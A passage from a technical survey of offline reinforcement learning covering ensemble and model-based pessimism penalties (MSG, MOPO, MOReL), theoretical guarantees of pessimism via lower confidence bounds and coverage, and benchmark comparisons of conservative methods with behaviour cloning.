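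As an example of what can go wrong, suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and let the penalty be one standard deviation.

- Y is an unrecorded action. The critics' values for it average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.
- Z is a recorded action that leads to the state where the policy takes Y, so the value of Y enters the target for Z.
- X is another unrecorded action. The network generalizes from Z to X in the opposite direction, so raising the value of Z by 1 lowers the value of X by 1. A straight line that turns about a fixed point behaves like this. The critics' values for X also have their own random spread, with a standard deviation of 1.

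With a shared target, every critic learns a value of $0.9\times(0-2)=-1.8$ for Z. Their values for X therefore average +1.8. Subtracting the standard deviation of 1 leaves 0.8, so pessimism about Y has made the estimate for X optimistic.

With independent targets, each critic's value for Z is 0.9 times its own value for Y. These values average 0, so the values for X also average 0. If the two sources of spread are independent, the standard deviation of the values for X is $\sqrt{1.8^2+1^2}\approx2.06$, and the penalized value of X is −2.06. Uncertainty about Y makes the value of X more uncertain, as it should.

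Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result for infinitely wide networks. With independent targets, the penalty is a standard deviation, which is never negative. With shared targets, the method computes the standard deviations before applying the network's pattern of generalization to them, which can make the penalty negative and so raise the value estimate. They ran 1,000 random simulations with linear critics and five short episodes of data each. After excluding cases where the values might diverge, they found at least one optimistic estimate in 221 simulations.

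The choice between independent and shared targets made a large difference in mazes where a four-legged robot had to reach a distant corner. MSG, which uses independent targets, solved these tasks with either four or 64 critics. Two versions with shared targets failed completely, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On simpler robot tasks, the shared minimum did as well as MSG with four critics, but with 64 its performance dropped significantly on seven of twelve datasets. An and colleagues obtained good results on the same robots with a shared minimum and anywhere from a handful of critics to 500. Shared targets can evidently work, but adding critics does not reliably make them safer.

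Independent targets guarantee only that the penalized value is below the ensemble's average. If all the critics overestimate an action by a similar amount, their values will differ little, so the penalty will be small and the estimate will stay too high. MSG subtracts four or eight standard deviations, which suggests that the spread between critics is much smaller than the errors that matter. If the critics' values were normally distributed, taking their minimum would require about 19,000 critics to lower the estimate by four standard deviations on average.

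MSG also sometimes needs a term like CQL's, which lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues found it necessary for narrow data, such as an expert's demonstrations, which contain hardly any bad actions, and for robots such as Hopper, whose movements can become chaotic after a small deviation.

Training an ensemble of 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training a single network. An ensemble that shares all its layers except the last runs almost as fast as one network, but this and other designs that reduce computation were very unreliable in the mazes.

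### Penalties on a learned model

An agent can learn a model that predicts the next state and reward for any state and action, rather than estimating values directly from the records. It can then use the model to generate any amount of simulated experience for training. *MOPO* (2020) builds on a method that simulates steps starting from recorded states and trains the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps. That earlier method worked surprisingly well offline even without a penalty.

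Without a penalty, the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose a maze's exit gives a reward of 100, $\gamma=0.9$, and the data contain a safe route of ten steps. That route is worth $100\times0.9^9\approx38.7$. If the data contain no examples of anyone walking into a certain wall, the model may predict that the agent can pass through it and reach the exit in two steps. This imaginary route is worth 90, so a planner that optimizes perfectly will choose it. Better planning makes the problem worse because it finds more such shortcuts. Simulated experience can also include states missing from the dataset, so the penalty has to cover unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

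MOPO lowers the predicted reward of each doubtful step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $u$ measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), $u$ is the largest standard deviation among the distributions predicted by an ensemble of models. The weight $\lambda$ converts this uncertainty into units of reward. In the maze, the planner rejects the imaginary route only if the penalty for its first step, $\lambda u$, exceeds $90-38.7=51.3$.

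Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a strict boundary instead. They divide state-action pairs into known and unknown ones, and any unknown pair leads to an artificial absorbing state, which the agent can never leave:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{the model's prediction} & \text{if }(s,a)\text{ is known}\\ \text{the absorbing state, with certainty} & \text{if }(s,a)\text{ is unknown}\end{cases}$$

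*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses several models to predict the next state and measures the average distance between the predictions of each pair of models. If the largest of these distances exceeds a threshold, the algorithm treats the state-action pair as unknown and sends it to an absorbing state. This state has a large negative reward, so the planner avoids it, and the predicted 90 beyond the wall no longer affects the planner's choice. A policy's performance in this altered model is approximately a lower bound on its performance in the real environment.

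MOReL and MOPO make different mistakes. Suppose the data contain no record of an open door, but the model correctly predicts that the agent can pass through it. MOReL will never use the door if the models' disagreement exceeds the threshold. MOPO may use it if the predicted gain is large enough, but it may also walk into a wall if the model wrongly predicts a large enough gain from doing so. Both methods fail if all the models wrongly predict that the way is clear.

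The reward in the absorbing state also affects whether the agent avoids unknown state-action pairs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulated episode at an unknown pair with a reward of zero, and notes that MOReL often uses a large negative reward. Zero discourages the agent from reaching unknown pairs only if continuing would be worth more than zero. If every step gives a reward of −1 and $\gamma=0.9$, continuing forever is worth −10, so ending the episode in an unknown region looks better to the agent.

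In theory, MOPO should improve safely on the behaviour policy if its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and $\lambda$ is suitable. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* reports that in practice MOPO often fails to match an expert, even when the dataset contains the expert's behaviour. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers can combine parts of these methods, such as MOReL's absorbing state and MOPO's penalty.

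### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it lowers | Sign of ignorance | When it can miss an overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Values of actions that $\mu$ favours more than the data do | The action is rare | The action is common but its recorded outcomes were lucky |
| Critic ensemble | Values on which the critics disagree | Spread of the values | The critics share the error |
| MOPO | Rewards for uncertain steps | Spread of the models' predictions | The models share the error, or the false gain exceeds the penalty |
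| MOReL | The outcome of any unknown step | Distance between predictions, compared with a threshold | The models share the error |

CQL requires the least information, only the actions in the dataset and a sample of alternatives. A critic ensemble relies on its critics disagreeing more wherever their values are wrong. A model-based method relies on a less direct signal, because it uses disagreement about the next state to estimate how wrong the return might be. For example, a tiny error in a robot's predicted position may hardly matter on open ground but be disastrous at the edge of a drop.

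In every case, the designer still has to set the strength of the penalty. CQL's continuous-control version adjusts $\alpha$ automatically during training, but the designer must instead choose a target for the gap between the two added terms. Without access to the environment, the designer can't test policies trained with different settings and keep the best one.

### Calibrating the penalty

Some recent work bases the penalty on distance from the data instead of ensemble disagreement. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) computes how far each recorded state-action pair is from its nearest neighbours in the dataset. Pairs closer than a chosen threshold receive no penalty. For the others, the penalty grows with distance and is multiplied by $2-1.5\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how dense the data are nearby. A pair with $\rho=0$ gets four times the penalty of one with $\rho=1$ at the same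 distance. The algorithm subtracts these penalties from the recorded rewards and then runs implicit Q-learning. It calculates the penalties once, before training, so it avoids the extra computation of an ensemble. But two actions can be close together and still have very different results, so the method depends on a measure of distance that reflects what matters for the task.

*UNIQ* (2026) keeps the ensemble and calibrates its uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on held-out data to set a threshold that only a chosen fraction of errors should exceed. It then varies the expectile $\tau$ of implicit Q-learning from state to state:

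$$\tau(s)=\tau_{\min}+\frac{\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}}{1+e^{\,k\,(u(s)-1)}}$$

Here $u(s)$ is the normalized uncertainty and $k$ controls how abruptly $\tau$ changes. With limits of 0.5 and 0.9, for example, $\tau$ would be close to 0.9 in familiar states, 0.7 at $u=1$, and close to 0.5 in very uncertain states. In the state where 90% of the records are worth 2 and 10% are worth 10, the learned value would therefore fall from nearly 6.0 toward 2.8, the average of the data, as uncertainty rises. The method also subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the values used in training targets.

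That multiple still varies by task. *UNIQ* chooses it using statistics from held-out data, which avoids testing policies in the real environment. But the held-out data come from the same behaviour policy as the training data, so they contain no outcomes for actions that policy never took and can only show how wrong the critics are about actions like those in the data.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) questions whether an explicit penalty is necessary. It relates many earlier methods, including BCQ, BEAR and implicit Q-learning, to robust planning, in which the agent prepares for the worst of a set of possible environments. In this view, calibrating a penalty means deciding which environments are plausible enough to include. A set that is too small may leave out the real environment, while one that is too large makes the agent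 give up good actions to guard against dangers that don't exist.

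## What does pessimism provably guarantee?

Conservative methods set their margins using indirect signs of uncertainty, such as how rare an action is or how much critics disagree. In a bandit, a problem with one state and one decision, statistical methods can provide margins with a known chance of failure. A bandit's actions are called arms.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the dataset has 1,000 trials of one arm, with a mean reward of 0.6, and a single trial of each of fifty other arms. Each of those fifty arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The chance that all fifty trials gave 0 is $0.7^{50}$, or about one in 56 million, so at least one of these worse arms almost certainly has a sample mean of 1, and on average fifteen do. An agent that picks the arm with the highest sample mean will then get an average reward of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

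Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample mean is likely to stray. For $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean is off by more than $b$ is at most $2e^{-2nb^2}$. If we allow each of $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms a failure probability of $\delta/|\mathcal{A}|$, all the margins hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

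The sample mean minus this margin is a lower confidence bound. With 51 arms and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds are:

| Arm | Trials | Sample mean | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Bad, and its trial paid 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.95 | −0.95 |
| Bad, and its trial paid 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.95 | −1.95 |

An agent that picks the arm with the highest lower bound chooses the good arm. For a bad arm to have a higher lower bound, it would need at least 18 trials and no losses, and the chance of winning 18 times in a row is about four in ten billion.

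This problem persists even when the best arm dominates the data. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove that for any dataset size of at least 500, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies over 90% of the data, yet choosing the arm with the highest sample mean still leads to an average loss of nearly 0.3.

### The central inequality

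Let $V_i$ be the estimate for arm $i$, $\mu_i$ its true value, $b_i$ its margin and $L_i = V_i - b_i$ its lower bound. Suppose that every margin holds, so each estimate is within $b_i$ of the truth. If $k$ is the arm with the highest lower bound and $j$ is any other arm, then

$$\mu_k \;\ge\; L_k \;\ge\; L_j \;=\; V_j - b_j \;\ge\; \mu_j - 2b_j$$

The first step holds because $L_k$ is a valid lower bound, the second because the agent chose $k$, and the last because $V_j$ is at most $b_j$ below $\mu_j$. If $j$ is the best arm, the agent loses at most twice that arm's margin, which is about 0.12 in the example. This guarantee does not depend on how wide the margins of the fifty bad arms are.

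If the agent instead picks the arm with the highest estimate, the same argument bounds its loss by $b_j + b_k$, where $b_k$ is the margin of the arm it chose. Picking the highest estimate favours arms with wide margins. In the example, $b_k$ is 1.95, so the bound is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

The inequality also addresses the optimizer's curse. If the margins hold, then $\mu_k \ge L_k$, so an agent that uses the lower bound as its forecast receives, on average, at least the reward it forecasts. Xiao, Wu and colleagues believe that the inequality was folklore before anyone published it (*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2021).

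Because $j$ can be any arm, the guarantee is useful even when the best arm has hardly any data. Suppose one of the fifty arms were really worth 0.9. The agent would still choose the arm worth 0.6 and lose 0.3, but it would be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best arm that has enough data for a reliable estimate.

### From one decision to many

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended this reasoning to tasks with $H$ steps. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates every action's reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and chooses the action with the highest result. That result becomes the state's value when the algorithm moves one step earlier.

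To analyse the loss, they define the error of an estimate $\hat Q_h$ at step $h$ as

$$\iota_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

The expectation uses the true probabilities, and $\hat V_{h+1}$ is the algorithm's own value for the next state. A negative $\iota$ is therefore an overestimate that arises at this step. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by exactly

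$$\begin{aligned}
&\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_h \iota_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}
\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h \iota_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}\\
&\quad+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h \big(\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big)\Big]}_{\text{optimization error}}
\end{aligned}$$

Spurious correlation is the total overestimation along the learned policy's path. Unbiased errors would average out to zero if the policy were independent of them, but the same data determine both, and the policy favours actions whose values are overestimated. Intrinsic uncertainty is the total underestimation along the optimal path, which does not depend on the data. Optimization error measures how far the learned policy falls short of maximizing its own estimates, and is never positive for a greedy policy.

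In the bandit, if the good arm is worth exactly 0.6, the split is:

| Rule | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimization error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sample mean | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Highest lower bound | 0.54 − 0.6 = −0.06 | 0.6 − 0.54 = 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Valid margins make every $\iota$ zero or positive, which removes the spurious correlation. They also keep $\iota$ below $2\Gamma_h$, because the estimate before the deduction can be at most $\Gamma_h$ too low and the deduction takes off another $\Gamma_h$. The total loss is therefore at most

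$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h \Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

This is the central inequality again, with the margins added up along the optimal path.

When the values are stored in a table and actions have predictable effects, each margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of records of that state-action pair. Suppose the optimal path has ten steps, nine with 9,999 records each and one with only three. The nine steps together contribute 0.09 to the sum, and the other contributes 0.5. One poorly recorded step can therefore account for most of the bound, while gaps in the data off the optimal path do not affect it.

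Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this kind in the worst case. When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, their upper and lower bounds on this loss differ only by factors that depend on $d$, $H$ and logarithms. If the data cover the optimal path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. The behaviour policy may be poor, and may even adapt to earlier outcomes, as long as the data come from the environment in which the agent will act.

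### Which policies must the data cover?

To measure coverage, let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair, and let $\mu(s,a)$ now be that pair's share of the data. The coverage coefficient of $\pi$ is the largest ratio between them:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Single-policy coverage requires a finite coefficient for one good policy, while all-policy coverage requires a common limit on the coefficients of every policy the agent might consider. In the bandit, the good arm supplies 1,000 of the 1,050 trials, so always choosing it has a coefficient of 1.05, while always choosing any one bad arm has a coefficient of 1,050. Error bounds typically grow with the square root of the coefficient, so a bound that depends on the worst-covered arm is about 32 times larger than one that depends only on the good arm.

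Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why ordinary Q-learning needs the stronger condition. Its loss in performance depends on errors along the paths of both the optimal policy and the policy it learns. The learned policy isn't known in advance, so the usual proofs assume that the data cover every policy it might learn. Such coverage can be impossible. If two actions at each of 20 steps always lead to new states, there are about a million separate paths, and no dataset can give every path more than about a millionth of its records. The worst coefficient is then at least a million, whereas a dataset of one good path has a coefficient of 1 for the policy that follows it.

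Coverage is about state-action pairs, not whole sequences of actions. Suppose there is only one state, and the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. About one 20-step episode in a million will consist entirely of the first action. But half of all recorded steps contain that action, so the policy that always chooses it has a coefficient of 2. Learning action values lets an agent combine steps from different episodes, which a method that reweights whole episodes can't do.

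### When imitation does better

In a bandit with $N$ trials, about $N/C^*$ are of the best arm, where $C^*$ is that arm's coverage coefficient. Substituting this count into the central inequality gives a loss of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst-case rate when $C^*$ is 2 or more.

If $C^*$ is below 2, the best arm supplies more than half of the data, at least on average. An agent that knows this can ignore the rewards and pick the most-played arm. Its expected loss is at most

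$$\exp\!\left[-N\left(\ln\frac{C^*}{2}+\frac12\ln\frac{1}{C^*-1}\right)\right]$$

If the best arm supplies 80% of the data, this equals $0.8^N$, or about two in ten billion after 100 trials. The corresponding rate for the lower-confidence-bound rule, $\sqrt{1.25/100}$, is about 0.11. Imitation does better because it uses the extra information that the behaviour policy usually chose the best arm, and it can fail completely when this is false.

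With a very large margin, the pessimistic rule picks the most-played arm, because the number of trials then outweighs the rewards. With a margin of zero, it picks the arm with the highest sample mean. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no margin between these extremes achieves the best rate on both sides of $C^* = 2$.

This conflict disappears in contextual bandits with at least two states, where the agent sees the state before making its single decision. The table gives the rates for $S$ states, ignoring constants and logarithms.

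| Problem | Data | Loss of the pessimistic rule | Lowest possible worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | $C^* \ge 2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
| Bandit | $1 \le C^* < 2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | Falls exponentially with $N$ |
| Contextual bandit | $C^* \ge 1$ | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N} + S/N$ | The same |
| Many steps | $C^* < 1 + 1/N$ | $S/\big((1-\gamma)^4N\big)$ | $\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}} + \frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}$ |
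| Many steps | $C^* \ge 1 + 1/N$ | $\sqrt{SC^*/\big((1-\gamma)^5N\big)}$ | The same as in the row above |

With 100 states and 10,000 records, the contextual rate is 0.01 for purely expert data ($C^* = 1$) and 0.11 when $C^* = 2$. The agent does not need to be told which kind of data it has. The $S/N$ term comes from states where the best action never appears in the dataset.

For tasks with many steps, the formulas describe how the loss shrinks but give poor estimates of how much data an agent needs. Suppose there are 100 states, $C^* = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards are at most 1, so no value exceeds 100. Reducing the loss to 1 then takes two trillion records by the upper formula and 100 million by the lower one. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that pessimism achieves the best dependence on $C^*$ for these tasks too, and they show that a variant of their algorithm does so in one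 simple example.

### Pessimism over whole value functions

Deducting a margin at every state-action pair can be too cautious, because the worst cases for different pairs may not be able to occur together. Suppose an action leads to state $x$ or state $y$ with equal probability. The agent's function approximator values $x$ at $5+w$ and $y$ at $5-w$, where the data allow any $w$ from −5 to 5. Each state on its own could be worth 0, so a pointwise lower bound gives the action a value of 0. But the two values average 5 for every $w$, so the action is worth 5, ignoring the discount, and no deduction is needed.

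Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to whole functions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of value functions that the approximator can represent and $\Pi$ the set of policies under consideration. For each policy, their method keeps every function in $\mathcal{F}$ that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data. It gives the policy the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to the starting state, and then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

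$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0,\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon}$ contains the functions whose estimated Bellman error is at most $\varepsilon$. The method estimates this error by taking the squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and its target $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, then subtracting the smallest squared difference that any function in $\mathcal{F}$ achieves on the same targets. The subtraction corrects for random next states, which make the squared difference large even for the true value function.

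If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to keep the true value function in the set, the lowest value is a valid lower bound, and the central inequality applies to whole policies. For $n$ recorded steps and any policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, the loss relative to $\pi$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The agent never has to calculate $C^\pi$, which would require knowing where each policy leads. The behaviour policy has a coefficient of 1, so the learned policy can be worse than it only by a statistical error that shrinks with more data.

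An earlier paper, *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), uses a more conservative Bellman update to find approximately the best policy within the explored region. According to Xie and colleagues, its algorithm must estimate how often each state-action pair occurs, which is hard when states have many dimensions. They also find that, for linear problems with few actions, their own result needs fewer samples than Jin and colleagues' by a factor of about $d$.

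The method takes a lot of computation because it has to search through all policies and find the worst plausible value function for each. A practical version alternates between finding a pessimistic value function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. Its general error bound shrinks only with the fifth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the original method.

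### Is pessimism the best rule?

The central inequality shows that pessimism works well when the best arm has plenty of data. Xiao and colleagues asked whether it is better than the alternatives in general. They studied rules that choose the arm with the highest value of

$$V_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of trials of arm $i$. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the highest sample mean, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which prefers arms with little data. Optimism seems perverse offline, as the agent will never learn from the arms it tries. Yet for fixed numbers of trials, all three rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has a much smaller loss in its worst environment.

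Reversing the first example shows why. If the numbers of trials stay the same but the well-tested arm is worth 0.3 and each of the fifty others 0.6, the pessimistic rule chooses the well-tested arm and loses 0.3. The other two rules almost certainly choose one of the better arms and lose nothing. The central inequality still holds, but it guarantees nothing because the best arm's margin is now 1.95. A worst case over all environments includes those in which the best arm has the least data, and every rule can do badly in those.

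A finer criterion would require a rule to come close to the best achievable loss in each environment separately. Xiao and colleagues prove that no such rule exists. Their proof uses two arms and two environments that differ only in which arm is better. A rule that favours the first arm does extremely well in one environment and worse in the other, but can still be minimax optimal. A rule that favours the second arm has the opposite strengths. In at least one environment, any single rule must have a much larger loss than the rule that favours the better arm, and the ratio of their losses grows without limit as the data increase. This benchmark is very demanding, since it compares each rule with one that already favours the right arm, but the result does rule out the kind of optimality that theorists use to rank online bandit algorithms.

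There are still reasons to prefer pessimism. Suppose someone picks $m$ of $k$ arms at random to test heavily, and tests the rest once. Optimism has an advantage only if the heavily tested arms are all worse than the others, whereas pessimism does well if just one of the heavily tested arms is good. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule has a smaller loss bound than the optimistic one with probability at least $1 - m!(k-m)!/k!$. This is 50% for two arms with one tested heavily, and 99.6% for ten arms with five tested heavily. In their simulations, the share of environments in which pessimism had the lowest actual loss also grew with the number of arms. Pessimism should have an even greater advantage when the behaviour policy has some skill, because such a policy tests good arms more often than chance.

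To justify pessimism formally, they divide the loss in each environment by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value when that arm is already known. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the other two can be arbitrarily bad. Jin and colleagues' optimality result uses a similar weighting, comparing the loss with the uncertainty along the optimal path, so the two papers' mathematical results are consistent. Pessimism is the right choice for someone who wants a small loss whenever the data are good enough to estimate the best policy's value, and who accepts a large loss when they are not.

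Minimizing the largest possible regret can lead to a different choice from pessimism. Suppose one arm is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.2 and 0.8. The pessimistic rule selects the first arm, which guarantees 0.4. But the worst-case regret is 0.4 for either arm, and choosing between them by a coin toss reduces the worst-case expected regret to 0.2. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show that maximizing the guaranteed return and minimizing regret are different goals.

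### What the proofs assume

The central inequality needs a valid lower bound for every arm the agent might choose. If the chosen arm's bound is too high by $e$, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises by $e$, and picking the arm with the highest bound tends to select such an arm. In the original bandit, margins of 0.1 for the bad arms would give the lucky ones lower bounds of 0.9, and the agent would choose one of them. Hoeffding's inequality prevents this by using the number of independent trials to set the margin. A neural network provides no such count for an action missing from its training data, and the critics in an ensemble can all make the same mistake. The bounds must also be reasonably tight. CQL's can be so loose for a policy unlike the behaviour policy that the guarantee is nearly worthless for that policy.

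The proofs for large state spaces also need a rich enough set of value functions. Realizability means that the set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true value function of each policy. This is usually enough in supervised learning, but here the value estimates can diverge even with infinite data and exact fitting. They diverge in the earlier two-state example with values $w$ and $2w$, even though setting $w = 0$ gives the correct values.

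The usual extra assumption is Bellman completeness, which requires that for every function in $\mathcal{F}$, the expected training target it produces is also in $\mathcal{F}$. Otherwise, the correct answer to the regression may lie outside $\mathcal{F}$. Adding functions to $\mathcal{F}$ can break this condition. Suppose a single action always earns 1 and returns to the same state, with $\gamma = 0.5$, so its value is 2. The set $\{2\}$ is complete because the target is $1 + 0.5\times2 = 2$. If we add the function 0, its target is 1, which is not in the set. A larger network may therefore satisfy the assumption less well than a smaller one.

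Jiang and Xie show that pessimism over whole functions works under somewhat weaker assumptions. Completeness has to hold only for the policy against which the agent is compared. Realizability is enough for all other policies, because their lower bounds must be valid but can be arbitrarily loose. The coverage requirement can also be weaker. If values are linear in known features, the data need to cover only the relevant combinations of features, so a policy may be well covered even if some of its state-action pairs never appear in the data.

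Designers of neural networks can't check either condition, because they don't know the true value functions. The proofs also assume that the algorithm finds the exact worst function in the set, but training finds only an approximate minimum. Jiang and Xie note that this nested optimization is manageable for linear functions but that its difficulty for neural networks is less clear. All these results also assume that the recorded rewards are the ones the designer wants the agent to maximize.

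Even if every assumption held, the bounds would be too loose to be useful for a network of realistic size. For a network with 1.7 million 32-bit parameters, roughly the size of DQN's, the logarithm of the number of possible functions is about 38 million. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1, perfect coverage and the 50 million steps that one Atari agent recorded, the formula for whole-function pessimism gives a bound of more than 8,000 on a loss that can't exceed 100. That figure leaves out constants and the term for the number of policies. Counting functions this way is crude, and finer measures of complexity can give smaller numbers, but the calculation shows how far the general theorem is from explaining the performance of a trained network.

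## How well do these methods work, and what limits them?

Theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how well a trained network will perform, so researchers compare offline methods by experiment. They train a policy on a fixed dataset, run it in a simulator and record its return. Most early tests used data from the training runs of online agents, and even simple baselines did well on them. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced more varied datasets, typically with a million steps each.

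| Tasks | Source of the data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d | Random, partly trained and expert policies, some of them mixed | Much of the behaviour is poor |
| AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze | Walks between various places in the maze | The only reward is at the goal |
| Adroit, where a robot hand handles a hammer, door, pen or ball | 25 human demonstrations per task, or a trained expert | Few or very similar examples |
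| Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm rearranges a kitchen | Human demonstrations | One dataset contains no complete solution |

D4RL converts each return to a score on which random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

If random actions earn 20 and the expert earns 3,020, a policy that earns 1,520 scores 50.

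The methods available in 2020 matched the behaviour policy when it was an expert and beat it when it was only partly trained. But adding expert data to a partly trained policy's data hardly improved their results, except on Hopper, and most methods failed on the larger mazes.

Newer benchmarks have longer tasks. The longest AntMaze task in D4RL takes at least about 400 steps, while crossing the largest maze in *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) takes a humanoid robot about 3,000. OGBench has 85 datasets without rewards, from which an agent must learn to reach any goal the tester sets. Its score is the average success rate over five pairs of starting states and goals, with several attempts at each. For each kind of task, Park and colleagues aimed to include at least one version that the best existing method solved only 20% to 30% of the time, so that better methods could score higher.

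OGBench also has single-task versions, which reward the agent for reaching one fixed goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) runs all its experiments on these versions and describes as commonly used a set of 50 tasks across ten environments. D4RL is also still available. *Minari* (2026), a public library of 338 offline datasets, includes 31 from D4RL.

### When does offline learning beat imitation?

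Behaviour cloning is the natural alternative to offline reinforcement learning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared it with a conservative method that subtracts a margin for uncertainty. They assumed that no episode can earn more than 1 in total, as in a task with a single reward for success. Let $S$ be the number of states, $N$ the number of records and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective length of the task. $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy, which is 1 for purely expert data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their upper bounds on the loss are:

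| Method | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | $\dfrac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\dfrac{SH}{N}$ |
| Conservative method | $\sqrt{\dfrac{C^*SH}{N}}+\dfrac{C^*SH}{N}$ |

The first term in cloning's bound doesn't shrink with more data, because a cloned policy copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose $S = H = 100$ and $C^* = 1.002$. With a million records, both bounds are about 0.11. With 100 million, the bound falls to 0.01 for the conservative method but only to 0.10 for cloning.

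If the data come from a perfect expert, cloning is hard to beat. The remaining loss comes from states that the data don't contain, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Offline reinforcement learning can still have an advantage when only a few states require a precise action. For example, a robot can take many routes across a wide room, but it has to steer carefully through a narrow doorway. Rewards let an offline method settle quickly on good enough actions in the open part of the room, while a cloned policy uses its data to imitate choices that hardly matter.

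In small grid worlds, Kumar and colleagues compared cloning, a behaviour constraint and a conservative method. Cloning did best on optimal data when the test began from the same places as the demonstrations. The other two methods did much better than cloning when the starting places differed or when data from a random policy were mixed in.

For larger tasks they used conservative Q-learning (CQL). The table gives average success rates over three training runs. The last column uses the same amount of data as the others, but from a noisy expert whose attempts often failed.

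| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL without tuning, expert data | CQL with tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | 53% | 21% | 56% | – |
| Medium ant maze, varied starts | 55% | 19% | 67% | – |
| Large ant maze | 5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Robot hand, hammer | 71% | 63% | 78% | – |
| Robot hand, door | 86% | 70% | 79% | – |
| Robot arm, open and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
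| Robot arm, close, open and grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Robot arm, pick, place, open and grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

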